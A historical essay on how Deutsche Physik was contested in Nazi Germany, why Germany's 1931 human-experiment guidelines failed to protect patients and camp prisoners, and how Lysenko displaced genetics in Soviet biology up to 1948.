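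On 15 July 1937, a far more dangerous attack appeared in *Das Schwarze Korps*, the SS newspaper. Stark and the newspaper's editors denounced Heisenberg as a "White Jew", meaning a non-Jew who thought like one, and as the "Ossietzky of physics", after a pacifist journalist whom the Nazis had put in a concentration camp. They wrote that Heisenberg and others like him must "disappear just as the Jews themselves". That September, Sommerfeld wrote to Einstein that the future looked bleak for German physics (*The Survival of Ernst Ising and the Struggle to Solve His Model*, 2022).

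Heisenberg appealed to Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, and his mother approached Himmler's mother on his behalf. The SS spent about a year investigating and interrogating him. The most important help came from Ludwig Prandtl, a leading aerodynamics researcher whose work on airflow and wind tunnels was valuable to a government building an air force. Prandtl wrote to Himmler on 12 July 1938.

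In the letter, which Hoffmann and Walker quote at length, Prandtl began by agreeing that some "non-Aryan" researchers were inferior and had peddled "Talmud-wares", and he thought it good that such work should disappear. But he said others were first-rate, and gave Hertz as his example because radio and the telegraph depended on Hertz's waves. He called Einstein insufferable as a person but "through and through first class" as a physicist. He argued that science had to accept the laws such people discovered because later discoveries rested on them.

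The last part of the letter is an ordinary defence of Merton's norm of universalism, and Prandtl may have been sincere about it. But to get Himmler to listen, he gave up the same norm as it applied to people, expressing contempt for Jewish scholars in general so that the SS would tolerate their equations.

Himmler replied nine days later, telling Heisenberg that he had forbidden further attacks and advising him to keep scientific results separate from the researchers' personal and political views when he taught. He wrote to his deputy Reinhard Heydrich that "we cannot afford to lose this man or have him killed", because Heisenberg was fairly young and could train others (quoted in *The rise of Nazism to the beginning of the war (1932–1939)*).

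Heisenberg owed his rescue to family connections, Prandtl's standing and a general expectation that a gifted theorist would be worth having. The prospect of an atomic bomb could not have played a part, because German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, five months after Himmler's decision.

The decision didn't get him the chair either, because other Party officials still opposed him. In 1939 the post went to Wilhelm Müller, an applied mechanics specialist with no standing in modern theory. At the opening of Munich's colloquium for theoretical physics, Müller and Stark gave lectures that they published as *Jüdische und deutsche Physik*, "Jewish and German physics" (Stark and Müller, 1941). Müller's appointment was the movement's greatest success, but it also showed other physicists what would happen to teaching if the movement won more posts.

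### The counterattack of 1940–42

By now Germany was at war, and the established physicists began to attack Deutsche Physik. Wolfgang Finkelnburg, a physicist and Party member, helped arrange a debate between the two sides in Munich in November 1940, with the Nazi lecturers' league observing. Those who stayed to the end agreed that theoretical physics was a necessary part of physics, that the facts behind special relativity were firmly established, and that quantum mechanics was physicists' only way to calculate what happens in atoms.

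In return, the theorists agreed to describe four-dimensional space-time as a useful mathematical aid rather than a new idea of space and time, and they disowned any connection between relativity and relativism as a view of life. The agreement gave physicists political permission to go on believing what the evidence had already shown, and no new experiment had prompted it.

At a second meeting, at Seefeld in the Austrian Alps in November 1942, the physicists settled on a history in which "Aryan" scientists such as Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had laid the foundations of relativity and Einstein had merely completed their work. Lorentz and Poincaré had worked out much of the mathematics of the special theory, which made the distortion easier to defend. *Compromising with Hitler* describes writing Einstein out of the theory's history as arguably Heisenberg's greatest compromise with Nazism.

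The two sides had ended up closer than either would have admitted. Rudolf Tomaschek, a prominent supporter of Deutsche Physik, had edited a standard textbook that used Lorentz's equations but omitted Einstein's name and his interpretation of them. Opponents of Deutsche Physik still accepted Einstein's interpretation, but they were now also prepared to leave out his name.

The German Physical Society took the case to the armed forces. Carl Ramsauer, a physicist at the electrical company AEG, became its chairman in 1940. Some younger Nazi members had wanted Abraham Esau, Stark's successor at the Reich institute, but the older members outvoted them. Ramsauer used his new powers to make Finkelnburg his deputy, telling Prandtl that he needed "a moderate party member" to handle "the more extreme colleagues".

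In January 1942 Ramsauer sent the education minister a long memorandum but intended it for military leaders and the armaments ministry. He warned that American physics had overtaken German physics and gave four reasons for the decline: university physics institutes received far too little money, theoretical physics was being pushed into the background, professorships had not always gone to the best candidates, and an academic career no longer attracted the most talented people. Only the second and third had much to do with Deutsche Physik. Stark had been retired for three years by then, so the memorandum was at least as much a request for money and status as a defence against him.

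Ramsauer attached to his memorandum a rebuttal of the claim that modern theoretical physics was Jewish, *Refuting Allegations* (published in English in 1996). In it, he defended Sommerfeld, Planck and Heisenberg against a "numerically small group" of extremists, but did not object to the fight against "Einstein's presumptuous Jewish speculations". When he published the memorandum after the war, he cut the antisemitic language and the references to the military without telling his readers.

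### Did usefulness or resistance defeat the movement?

Walker starts his explanation with the Nazi government, in which many officials and agencies below Hitler competed for power and few of them cared about physics. Stark had found patrons among them, so the physicists he threatened had to find their own, and they eventually did much better at it than he had. Walker compares Deutsche Physik with the storm troopers, who helped the Nazis seize power but became a nuisance once the leaders wanted order and rearmament.

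The patrons expected something in return for their support. Gordin and colleagues argue that the main effect of "Aryan science" was to drive other scientists "further and faster" towards the Nazis, since scientists protected themselves by becoming more useful. On this view, the physicists defeated Deutsche Physik by promising better weapons.

Deutsche Physik failed partly because Nazi ideology didn't require anyone to reject relativity. *Physicists in times of war* recounts how Pascual Jordan, a founder of quantum mechanics and an enthusiastic Nazi, tried to persuade Party leaders that modern physics was the best antidote to Bolshevik materialism. The young Nazis who wanted to bring the Physical Society closer to the state were not followers of Lenard and Stark either. An official could therefore support Heisenberg without feeling that he had betrayed Nazism.

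Alan Beyerchen's pioneering history, *Scientists under Hitler* (1977), puts more weight on the profession's defence of its own standards. It describes a small political faction facing a majority of physicists who wanted to get on with physics. Walker's *Collaborative relations and irresponsible purity* (2024) sets out the historian Herbert Mehrtens's 1980 criticism of this picture. Mehrtens thought that Beyerchen concentrated on famous men and fundamental research, and so neglected everyday laboratory work, industry and the war. He found "little to report" of real resistance to Nazism among physicists. He argued that defending pure research under Hitler was itself a political act, and that doing so with the backing of Army Ordnance, the army's weapons office, was collaboration.

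Mehrtens also questioned the idea that only "Aryan science" was ideological. Scientists who rejected Aryan science usually said that they worked "in the service of the people", but by then the Nazis had decided who belonged to the people.

Beyerchen's explanation fits the early years better. At Würzburg in 1933, Laue did not appeal to the military value of physics, and the members who preferred Mey to Stark were defending their right to run their own society. Their choice kept a hostile president away from the journals when few officials were interested in theoretical physics. Walker himself describes the outcome as the physics community reasserting its existing patterns of authority. Stark lost his position at the Research Foundation in 1936 more because of his own quarrels than because of physicists' resistance or usefulness. Usefulness mattered most from 1938, when physicists needed protection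 from the SS and then wanted to win back ground from Müller and his allies.

But professional resistance had narrow aims. Its high point was probably a memorial ceremony in 1935 for Fritz Haber, the chemist who had resigned over the dismissals. Planck held it although the education ministry had forbidden professors to attend, and some sent their wives instead. The organisers insisted that they were not protesting. After 1945, former officers of the Physical Society presented their quarrel with Deutsche Physik as a struggle against Nazism and said little about their friends in the military.

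### What survived

Physics in Germany survived almost intact. Physicists could still use relativity and quantum mechanics, publish on both, and test claims by the usual methods. Specialists kept citing Einstein in journals, but others dropped his name from textbooks and the official history. Teaching suffered wherever the movement's supporters had won posts, most of all in Munich.

The Physical Society kept its scientific standards when awarding its highest honour, the Planck Medal for theoretical physics, but gave up treating physicists equally. After 1933 it did not award the medal again until 1937, when it chose Erwin Schrödinger, who had left his Berlin post voluntarily. One member of the executive committee refused to vote for him until the education ministry had explicitly agreed, because he thought the ministry's silence might be a trap. In January 1938 Heisenberg nominated Jordan,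 saying that Jordan had done at least as much for quantum mechanics as Max Born, and that the society could not honour Born "at the moment". Born was Jewish and in exile. The ministry ruled out the Italian Enrico Fermi because his wife was Jewish. Every candidate was an outstanding physicist, so the exclusions were not apparent from the list of winners.

The German Physical Society had kept its Jewish members longer than the organisations of chemists, mathematicians and engineers. In December 1938, under pressure from the ministry and from the society's own Nazi activists, its chairman, Peter Debye, asked the remaining Jewish members to resign. Earlier, Planck and Heisenberg had tried to rebuild physics after the dismissals by looking for good physicists who were "Aryan" enough to be appointed. Walker points out that this made them appear to accept the racial policy, whatever they thought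 of it.

Physicists also lost much of their independence from the war effort. Heisenberg led research on nuclear fission for the government. According to Cassidy (2000), he also travelled to occupied countries as a representative of the German office for cultural propaganda. In December 1943 he visited Kraków as the guest of Hans Frank, who governed occupied Poland. *Heisenberg in Poland* notes that the Germans had liquidated the ghettos of Warsaw and Kraków eight months earlier.

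The society gave Born the Planck Medal in 1948, but took several more years to apologise to the members it had driven out and invite them back. Einstein nominated candidates for the medal in the 1950s but never rejoined.

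## Why did Germany's rules on human experiments fail to protect people?

Two years before Hitler took power, Germany's interior ministry issued guidelines on human experiments that were in some ways stricter than the Nuremberg Code of 1947. The Nazis never formally repealed them. The guidelines failed largely because they relied on doctors to police themselves, and the newspapers and politicians who had exposed earlier abuses lost their freedom in 1933. The patients and prisoners used in experiments also had no powerful patrons, unlike German physicists, who kept their theories partly because they found powerful people who needed them.

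### From scandal to regulation

In the 1890s Albert Neisser, who had discovered the bacterium that causes gonorrhoea, injected eight healthy people, among them prostitutes, with a serum he hoped would work against syphilis (Moll and Krischel, 2023, *Die Genese des Informed Consent im Kontext der medizinischen Forschungsethik 1900–1931*). Four later developed syphilis, but Neisser was convinced that the prostitutes had caught it in the "normal" way. One of his assistants said that they had never injected anyone who expressly refused, but that Neisser probably knew they would get nowhere by telling people the whole truth.

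An anonymous letter to a Munich newspaper in 1899 set off a public debate that spread to the Prussian parliament. In December 1900 a disciplinary court reprimanded Neisser and fined him 300 marks, and a few years later he became a full professor. The Prussian minister responsible for medicine also sent hospitals a directive. It banned procedures that did not serve diagnosis, treatment or immunisation, unless the subject was a competent adult who had clearly consented after hearing about the possible harm.

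The directive had a large gap because it did not cover treatment or immunisation. Paul Ehrlich tried his syphilis drug on several hundred patients without first obtaining their consent. In 1912 the tuberculosis researcher Friedrich Franz Friedmann vaccinated 53 orphans without asking their guardians, a case that the Social Democratic newspaper *Vorwärts* reported. Both men could describe their work in these terms.

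The worst scandal came in Lübeck in 1930. Doctors in many countries were already using BCG, a live tuberculosis vaccine from the Pasteur Institute in Paris, but the German Health Office had advised waiting for more experiments before testing it on people. *Vaccine Development Against Tuberculosis Over the Last 140 Years* describes how the head of Lübeck's health office, Ernst Altstaedt, and the director of its general hospital, Georg Deycke, organised a large campaign anyway. They obtained a culture from Paris, and a notice in the local newspapers encouraged parents to have their newborns vaccinated.

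Fox, Orlova and Schurr (2016) report in *Tuberculosis in Newborns* that 251 babies swallowed vaccine contaminated with virulent tuberculosis bacteria. Of these, 72 died and 173 fell ill but survived. Moll and Krischel put the deaths at 77. They write that the laboratory had not clearly separated the vaccine from its infectious cultures, and that nobody had tested the vaccine on animals. Two medical professionals went to prison after a long investigation, according to *BCG vaccination*.

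The parents had not known they were taking a risk. *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* (White, 2020) explains that Albert Calmette, one of the vaccine's inventors, persuaded a court that the vaccine was a routine preventive treatment and no longer an experiment. Doctors therefore had no duty to warn the parents.

Julius Moses, a doctor and Social Democratic member of parliament, had been campaigning against what he called "experimental mania". White credits him with drafting new guidelines, though the Reich Health Council, a government advisory body, produced the official text after negotiating with Moses and other physicians. The interior ministry issued the guidelines on 28 February 1931. As in 1900, the pressure had come from the press and parliament, not from the medical profession.

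### What the guidelines required

The guidelines had fourteen sections, which *German Guidelines on Human Experimentation* reproduces in English. They distinguished "innovative therapy", an insufficiently tested treatment meant to help a particular patient, from "scientific experimentation", which served only research. Doctors needed consent for both, so they could no longer avoid asking by calling an untested vaccine a treatment.

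Consent had to be unambiguous and follow "relevant information provided in advance". Doctors could proceed without consent only when treatment was urgently needed to save a life or prevent serious harm and they could not obtain consent in time. They had to weigh the risks against the benefits and, where possible, test a new treatment on animals first. A section on live microorganisms required "extreme caution", which seems to be a response to Lübeck.

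Several provisions were meant to protect people who could not easily refuse. They required doctors to take particular care before giving a new treatment to anyone under 18, and banned experiments that endangered a minor in any way. They also banned exploiting a patient's poverty or other social hardship, and experimenting on the dying.

Only the physician in charge, or a doctor acting on that physician's express instructions, could carry out the work in a hospital, and the physician in charge was fully responsible for it. Each case also required a written report that explained its purpose and justification and confirmed that the patient had been informed and had consented.

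Moll and Krischel note a weakness in the German text, which called for *zweckentsprechende Belehrung* (instruction suited to the purpose) and so left doctors to decide how much a patient needed to hear. But they also point out that by considering the social conditions of research, the guidelines went further than the Nuremberg Code did sixteen years later.

### Who could enforce them?

The guidelines did not provide for an inspector or set any penalties. They required a report but did not specify who should receive it. The physician in charge was responsible for applying the rules, and might well be the person most eager to run the experiment. Nurses who saw a doctor break the rules had no protected way to report it, and patients had no procedure for complaining.

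Historians disagree about whether the guidelines were enforceable law or mere recommendations. The historian Volker Roelcke takes a middle position in *The use and abuse of medical research ethics* (2017). He argues that the guidelines were not legally binding in themselves but served as a reference standard, spelling out what existing law already expected of doctors, much as engineering law refers to "the state of science and technology". Historians also disagree about how long the guidelines lasted. Moll and Krischel say they formally remained valid until 1945, while Roelcke dates their end to the early 1960s.

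If Roelcke is right, the guidelines could help a patient only if someone was willing to take a doctor to court. This was possible in the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy before Nazi rule. The Lübeck convictions concerned vaccinations that doctors had given before the guidelines existed. Ordinary law, under the scrutiny of a free press, had done more for those families than the guidelines later did for anyone in a camp. Hanauske-Abel (1996), in *Not a Slippery Slope or Sudden Subversion*, writes that Hitler's government stopped enforcing the rules on human experiments while introducing a very strict law to protect animals.

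Roelcke's findings complicate that claim. A popular handbook of conduct for young doctors reprinted the full guidelines in four editions between 1935 and 1942, under the heading "Laws and Decrees". A Munich professor of hygiene explained the need for consent in a textbook published in 1942 and 1944. Hans Reiter, who ran the Reich Health Office and firmly supported Nazi racial policy, insisted in two documented cases that doctors follow the guidelines. Both cases concerned German citizens or children.

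But there is little sign that ordinary researchers followed the guidelines. Roelcke examined 771 medical dissertations completed at the University of Giessen between 1932 and 1951. Of these, 120 involved direct interventions on people, and none of the 120 mentioned the guidelines or documented consent. Some patients may have agreed without the student recording it, but the guidelines required a record. Students wrote some of these dissertations before Hitler took power or after he fell, so the rules were probably weak in ordinary hospitals even without a dictatorship.

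### The experiments on prisoners

In the concentration camps, doctors deliberately infected, injured and sterilised prisoners, many of whom died. *The victims of unethical human experiments and coerced research under National Socialism* (Weindling, von Villiez and colleagues, 2016) documents at least 15,750 victims of coerced research in the camps and elsewhere. The experiments increased rapidly from 1942, peaked in 1943 and continued until the end of the war. More victims survived than died, though many survivors had severe injuries. Poles, both Jewish and Catholic, were the largest national group.

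The figure is a minimum because it includes only victims the researchers could document. *Contextualizing Contemporary Research Ethics Policies and Practices in Significant Historical Events* (Mead Jasperse and Kelly, 2023) cites the same research for the estimate that the true number is probably more than twice as high.

Weindling (2015), in *The Nuremberg Trials and Their Legacy for the Rights of Patients*, explains why the count of victims took so long. After the war, an international commission began documenting all the unethical experiments but lacked the resources to finish. For decades afterwards, researchers identified only small groups of victims, such as twenty children whom the journalist Günther Schwarberg traced. Privacy rules stopped archives from releasing victims' names without their consent, but nobody could ask for that consent without knowing the names. Weindling thinks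 these rules mainly protected the perpetrators.

The camp experiments broke nearly every provision of the guidelines, which were still in print. Reiter's two cases help explain how this could happen. Officials could apply the guidelines to German citizens and ignore them for anyone the state had placed outside its protection. Prisoners protested that the experiments violated their rights, and some resisted or sabotaged them, but they had no court or inspector to appeal to.

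The doctors published some of their work, and a foreign reader could detect a crime from the data but had no power to stop it. In December 1943 the British medical journal *The Lancet* reviewed a German paper on typhus vaccines by Erwin Ding, an SS officer who ran the typhus station at the Buchenwald camp. According to *Before thalidomide*, the reviewer noticed that Ding knew the exact day on which several hundred people had become infected, and invited readers to "make their own deductions".

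Some of this research took place outside the camps. Hanauske-Abel describes how Georg Schaltenbrand, a Harvard-trained neurologist, experimented on uninformed subjects at the University of Würzburg.

### Gradual decline or rapid alignment?

Leo Alexander, an American medical expert at the Nuremberg trial, thought that German doctors had first accepted that some lives were not worth living, then gradually applied this idea to more and more groups. The German Chamber of Physicians long preferred to say that the Nazis had overwhelmed the profession. Its president, Karsten Vilmar, claimed that by the time doctors could see clearly it was "too late to do anything", and that at most 400 doctors were guilty.

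Hanauske-Abel rejects both accounts. He searched the leading German medical journals of 1933, excluding the Nazi ones, and found that medical leaders moved faster than the government. Stauder, the elected head of the two largest medical associations, telegraphed Hitler on 21 March to offer their services. Two days later the associations decided to act against their Jewish members. The government did not issue its first decree aimed specifically at Jewish doctors until 22 April, and Haedenkamp, an official of one of the associations, helped write it. By then Stauder had handed over the leadership to a Nazi colleague, Gerhard Wagner, "by voluntary agreement".

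This was self-coordination, as at the Kaiser Wilhelm Society, but the doctors were much more enthusiastic and profited more clearly. About 17 per cent of German doctors counted as Jewish under the new definitions, and their exclusion created vacancies for others. Doctors' incomes rose by 11.3 per cent within a year. The associations had petitioned for a law on eugenic sterilisation in November 1932, before Hitler took power. By 1937 doctors were applying the Nazi sterilisation law so eagerly that Wagner himself complained to Hitler. He said they were sterilising whole families who had merely lacked the schooling to pass an intelligence test.

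These documents weaken the Chamber's story, and Germany's doctors officially acknowledged their profession's responsibility in 2012. But the documents are better evidence about the leaders than about the country's 52,518 physicians, few of whom wrote for the journals. A study of a single year also cannot rule out an earlier decline. The sterilisation petition that Hanauske-Abel himself cites suggests one, and Silver (2003), in *The Decline of German Medicine, 1933–45*, traces the profession's troubles to the growth of nationalism from the end of the nineteenth century.

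The two explanations apply to different stages. The medical associations aligned themselves with the government within weeks, but the camp experiments became common only nine years later, after doctors had taken part in forced sterilisation and then in the murder of about 70,000 psychiatric patients. The early alignment removed many of the people who might have objected, and each later step made the next easier to accept.

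Roelcke offers a further explanation, which does not assume that doctors' characters changed. According to a review in sehepunkte (2005), he argues that the researchers followed the "intrinsic logic" of their disciplines and took advantage of unrestricted access to human beings.

Neisser, working under a constitutional government, had also put his research ahead of his subjects, but in 1899 a newspaper could still print an anonymous letter about him.

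### Which standards had existed?

In December 1946 American judges at Nuremberg began trying twenty doctors and three officials for the experiments. Several defendants argued that no law or accepted standard had separated legal experiments from illegal ones. The prosecution's expert witness, the American physiologist Andrew Ivy, replied that the guidelines had bound German doctors since 1931, and that doctors throughout the civilised world followed similar principles.

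A defence lawyer asked Ivy whether the American Medical Association had ever printed such principles. Ivy conceded that it had not before 1946, but said that doctors had understood them as common practice. The association published its rules on 28 December 1946, after the trial began, and based them on Ivy's own proposals. He also had a reason to portray the crimes as a departure from normal medicine, because he feared that the trial would turn the public against all research on human subjects.

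The defence also used the guidelines, claiming that German researchers had obeyed them. Weindling calls this claim misleading in *Medical Ethics in the 70 Years after the Nuremberg Code* (Czech, Druml and Weindling, 2018). *The Nuremberg Code and the Nuremberg Trial* (1996) adds that the medical profession's own codes of ethics did not deal with consent at the time. The German guidelines do not contradict this, because they came from a ministry rather than the profession. Ivy was therefore right that Germany had a written standard, but had little evidence that doctors anywhere generally followed it.

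Survivors did much to bring the case about. In March 1945, prisoner doctors liberated from Auschwitz publicly called on the Allies to prosecute those responsible, and victims testified at the trial against the men who had experimented on them. Ivy discovered that one defendant, Wilhelm Beiglböck, had altered his records to hide how badly his seawater experiments at Dachau had affected the prisoners, and the judges increased his sentence because of this.

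In their August 1947 judgment, the judges listed ten conditions for permissible experiments, drawing on drafts by Ivy and Alexander. Writers began calling this list the Nuremberg Code in the 1960s. The table compares it with the two earlier German texts.

| | Prussian directive, 1900 | Reich guidelines, 1931 | Nuremberg Code, 1947 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Required, except for diagnosis, treatment and immunisation | Required for experiments and, except in emergencies, for new treatments | Required for every experiment |
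| Minors | Excluded from the procedures it covered | No experiment that endangers them | No specific rule |
| Social hardship | No rule | No exploitation of it | No specific rule, but consent must be free of coercion |
| Stopping an experiment | No rule | No rule | The subject may end it |
| Written record | In the patient's notes | A report that confirms consent | No rule |
| Independent inspection | None | None | None |

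The Code gave subjects the right to stop an experiment, which the guidelines had not. But it did not create an independent body to enforce that right, protect an assistant who reported a superior, or give subjects anywhere to complain.

Its limits became clear almost at once. In 1947–48 another American court at Nuremberg tried managers of the chemical company IG Farben, partly over drug tests on camp prisoners. The defendants argued that the word *Versuch* in their doctors' reports meant "test", not "experiment", and the judges gave them the benefit of the doubt. The 1931 guidelines would have required consent either way, because they required it for new treatments as well as experiments.

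In Czech and colleagues' collection, Roelcke quotes a letter that Heinrich Hörlein, one of the acquitted managers, wrote in 1949 to Paul Martini, a leading expert on clinical trials. "Fortunately, the Court did not know the Richtlinien", Hörlein wrote, using the German name for the guidelines, and he suggested removing the risk they posed to researchers. Martini agreed that the section on consent was a "trap" but advised waiting, because memories of the Nazi period had left the public too sensitive. West Germany's drug law of 1961 did not require companies to carry out clinical trials before selling a new medicine, which allowed them to bypass the guidelines' rules on consent.

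## How did Lysenko displace genetics and escape proper tests?

Trofim Lysenko won the kind of control over Soviet biology that Johannes Stark had wanted over German physics. He promised bigger harvests to officials who badly needed them, and they ordered farms to use his methods before the methods had been properly tested. By the time other scientists could show that his best-known method did almost no good, he was powerful enough to ignore them. Genetics was the science that best explained why he was wrong, and in 1948 he got Stalin's support for banning it.

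### What Lysenko claimed

Farmers sow winter wheat in autumn. The young plants need weeks of cold before they can flower, so winter wheat sown in spring usually grows leaves but no grain. Vernalization supplies the cold artificially, in a process in which the farmer wets the seed until it begins to sprout, keeps it cold for some weeks and then sows it in spring. The plants ripen that summer. This would be useful wherever hard frosts kill winter wheat.

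The effect is real, but Lysenko did not discover it. *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) names researchers in the United States, Russia and Germany who had studied it before him. None of them had found that it increased yields.

Lysenko was born in 1898 to a peasant family in Ukraine and studied agronomy by correspondence. He worked at a research station in Azerbaijan, where he looked for beans that would grow through the winter as animal feed. A visitor there thought he was fearless and talented but uneducated, and that he saw himself as "a new Messiah of biological science" (quoted in Times Higher Education's *Why dogma into science won't go*). In January 1929 he presented his results to a large congress of geneticists and breeders in Leningrad and got a cool reception, according to Donner's *Tapaus Lysenko*.

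Lysenko at first wrote only about how temperature affects plant growth, but in the mid-1930s he added a theory of heredity. DeJong-Lambert and Krementsov (2017), in *The Lysenko Controversy as a Global Phenomenon, Volume 1*, describe its central idea as the "transformation of heredity" by outside conditions. Lysenko claimed that chilling winter wheat seed could turn it into spring wheat whose descendants would also be spring wheat. He also claimed that grafting two plants together produced a hybrid that passed on the characteristics of both. By the late 1940s he was saying he could make wheat plants produce rye seeds just by changing their growing conditions, according to The Scientist's *Stamping Out Science, 1948*.

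Geneticists held that organisms inherit their characteristics through genes, material units carried on the chromosomes. Chilling a seed changes how that plant grows but not its genes, so its offspring will need chilling again. In a summary translated by the CIA, Lysenko caricatured genetics as the belief that hereditary changes do not depend on the environment at all. The American geneticist Hermann Muller, who worked in the Soviet Union in the 1930s, had shown in 1926 that X-rays cause mutations. Geneticists did deny that the environment produces the particular changes an organism needs.

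Geneticists believed breeders had to cross plants and select the best offspring over several generations, and they promised new varieties of grain in four or five years. Lysenko claimed breeders could train a plant to have the traits they wanted, and he promised new varieties in two or three years.

### How he avoided proper tests

In November 1929 four leading plant scientists called vernalization promising in the Soviet agricultural newspaper and advised comprehensive testing before farms adopted it widely. The authorities ignored this advice and in 1931 ordered the immediate use of vernalization.

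Officials in Ukraine were the first to take up vernalization, which the republic's agriculture commissar, Aleksandr Shlikhter, promoted as a miracle technique. A chapter in deJong-Lambert and Krementsov's collection argues that the Soviet newspapers historians once credited with making Lysenko famous were repeating what the Ukrainian agriculture ministry told them, and that ministry officials had their own motives for favouring him.

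Once thousands of farms were using vernalization, Lysenko could collect results from them instead of running controlled experiments. He claimed that the method raised wheat yields by 15 per cent. According to the blog A Medley of Potpourri (2019), this figure was based solely on farmers' questionnaires.

An invented example shows how badly such a survey can mislead. Suppose a district has ten wheat fields of equal size. Five have good soil and yield 1,000 kilograms per hectare, and five have poor soil and yield 600. Suppose too that vernalization ruins the seed on one treated field in five, so that nothing grows there, and has no effect on the yield of the others.

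The farm managers want the vernalized seed to do well, so they sow it on four good fields and one poor one. The poor field fails, and its manager blames the weather and leaves it out of his answer. The four reported fields average 1,000 kilograms. The ordinary seed, sown on one good field and four poor ones, averages 680, so the treatment seems to have raised yields by almost half.

Now suppose the managers draw lots to decide which of many such fields to vernalize. The two groups then contain about the same mix of soils, and both would average 800 kilograms without the treatment. If the managers count every failed field as zero, the vernalized group averages only 640.

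| How the managers compare the fields | Vernalized (kg per hectare) | Ordinary (kg per hectare) | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| They choose the fields and leave out the failure | 1,000 | 680 | +47% |
| They choose the fields but count the failure | 800 | 680 | +18% |
| They draw lots and count every failure | 640 | 800 | −20% |

So a method that destroys a fifth of the crop can look like a success even if nobody lies outright. Soviet farm managers also had good reason to lie, since officials often treated failure as sabotage.

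Lysenko was also careless in his own experiments. He disliked statistics and saw no need for proper controls (untreated plants grown under the same conditions for comparison). *The Scientist* describes trials with two plants in which Lysenko left one out of the results if it died.

Other scientists did make the comparison properly. The plant breeder Petr Konstantinov found that vernalization raised wheat yields by 4 kilograms per hectare, according to *Revelations in Science*, an article in the magazine Huxley. That is about half of 1 per cent of the 700 to 800 kilograms per hectare that an ordinary Soviet wheat field yielded in the 1940s. Lysenko's figure of 15 per cent would have meant a gain of more than 100 kilograms. The treatment also exposed the crop to smut, a fungal disease, and used extra seed. Farmers sow at least 100 kilograms of wheat per hectare, so using even 5 per cent more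 seed would cancel out the gain.

By 1935 it was clear that vernalization took far too much labour and could reduce the share of seeds that sprouted. Yet according to Huxley, the area sown with vernalized seed grew from 2.1 million hectares in 1935 to 8.9 million in 1937 and 14 million in 1940. Farms may have exaggerated these figures to please their superiors, but the government evidently still wanted the totals to rise.

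Lysenko usually answered a failure with a new promise. In late 1946 Stalin gave him 200 grams of seed of branching wheat, a plant whose ears divide and carry more grain. Lysenko knew that earlier attempts to grow it on farms had failed, but he promised to make it succeed within two or three years and spoke of yields of 15,000 kilograms per hectare, about twenty times the usual figure. Each promise took years to check, and he had normally made another by then.

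Lysenko blamed enemies for any failures he could not hide. This explanation appealed to Stalin, who was already looking for enemies everywhere, and it made presenting contrary evidence dangerous for critics. A breeder's report that vernalized wheat had done badly became evidence of sabotage, and the breeder might be the first suspect.

### Vavilov's support and his fall

Lysenko could not have risen so quickly without help from real scientists. The most important was Nikolai Vavilov, who had collected seeds in about fifty countries, hoping to end hunger. In 1929 he became the first president of VASKhNIL, the Lenin All-Union Academy of Agricultural Sciences, which directed a large network of research institutes and experimental stations.

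Vavilov had good reason to be interested in vernalization, which could help breeders cross plants from different parts of the world. These plants flower at different times, but chilling the seeds could make them flower together. He praised Lysenko's work at an international congress in Ithaca, New York, in 1932. Soon afterwards the Soviet agriculture commissar asked him to give Lysenko every assistance, and he did so in good faith. Vavilov valued vernalization as a laboratory technique, but his support made the officials' claim that it would increase harvests look sounder than it was.

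In the early 1930s Lysenko found another ally in Isaak Prezent, a philosopher who led the Society of Marxist Biologists. Prezent helped Lysenko turn his ideas about growing plants into a general theory of heredity and evolution that sounded both Marxist and Darwinian. They called it Michurinist biology after Ivan Michurin, a popular plant breeder who had recently died. Vavilov broke with Lysenko over these claims in the mid-1930s.

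Geneticists then tried to stop Lysenko through open debate, criticising his experiments and theory in detail at a week-long meeting of VASKhNIL in December 1936. His supporters answered by calling genetics foreign, racist, fascist and useless to farmers. The charge of racism was awkward because some geneticists had supported eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity through selective breeding. The geneticists pointed out that they and their foreign colleagues were campaigning against Nazi racial theories.

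The debate brought genetics more research money but damaged its reputation among Party officials. The Politburo, the Party's highest committee, postponed an international genetics congress due to meet in Moscow in 1937, and the organisers moved it to Edinburgh.

Stalin's Great Terror also reached the agricultural scientists. The government had removed Vavilov as president of the agricultural academy, VASKhNIL, in 1935. In April 1937 Lysenko complained at a meeting that the academy's leaders were giving his work too little support. The secret police shot the new president and two of his deputies soon afterwards. They shot 12 of the academy's 52 full members between 1936 and 1938. Lysenko became president in 1938.

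A second debate took place in October 1939, after geneticists appealed to Andrei Zhdanov, one of Stalin's closest associates. This time the judges were Party philosophers who edited the journal *Under the Banner of Marxism*. Germany and the Soviet Union had signed a pact in August, so Lysenko stopped calling genetics a fascist science, and the geneticists said less about their opposition to fascism. Neither side won. The philosophers criticised Lysenko for using his official powers against opponents but agreed with him that genetics was impractical.

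The secret police settled the dispute by arresting Vavilov in 1940. In June 1939, Prezent and Lysenko had written to the prime minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, accusing Vavilov of anti-Soviet statements and of trying to make it seem that the country persecuted science. Borinskaya and colleagues write that this letter prompted the arrest. *Exploring the nature of science through courage and purpose* also blames Stalin's impatience with the slow pace of plant breeding, which had turned him against Vavilov. Vavilov died of starvation in prison in early 1943.

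Lysenko took over Vavilov's Institute of Genetics. A former student who had sided with Lysenko took over Vavilov's other institute, which kept his seed collection, and dismissed nearly all of Vavilov's followers. At that institute alone, at least 10 leading researchers were shot or died in prison, 12 more spent years in prison or exile, and more than 26 lost their jobs. Borinskaya and colleagues compare this with all of Nazi Germany, where they count two biologists arrested and murdered and 39 dismissed for political or racial reasons.

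### The session of August 1948

Genetics was still legal, and biologists taught it in schools and universities and criticised Lysenko in public. Their position improved for two years after the Second World War. In 1945 the plant geneticist Anton Zhebrak, who had gained influence in the government, asked British and American colleagues to open a "second front" against Lysenko. These colleagues translated Lysenko's main book on heredity so that others could judge it, and published more than a dozen critical reviews and articles. DeJong-Lambert and Krementsov write that this campaign made a serious impression on Soviet officials.

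When the Cold War began, these foreign friends became a liability, and from the summer of 1947 Lysenko's side could attack Zhebrak and others for their links with the West. A new famine, which had killed about 2 million people, also needed explaining. In October Lysenko wrote to Stalin about his branching wheat and asked for official action against geneticists. Stalin, who believed that organisms inherit acquired characteristics, answered four days later that "the future belongs to Michurin".

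Lysenko's opponents tried once more in April 1948, when Yuri Zhdanov, Andrei Zhdanov's son and the official in charge of science in the Party's Central Committee, criticised Lysenko in a lecture. Lysenko complained to Stalin and offered to resign. Stalin sided with him, and Yuri Zhdanov had to write a letter of repentance (*Lysenkoism in Biology*, Seventeen Moments in Soviet History).

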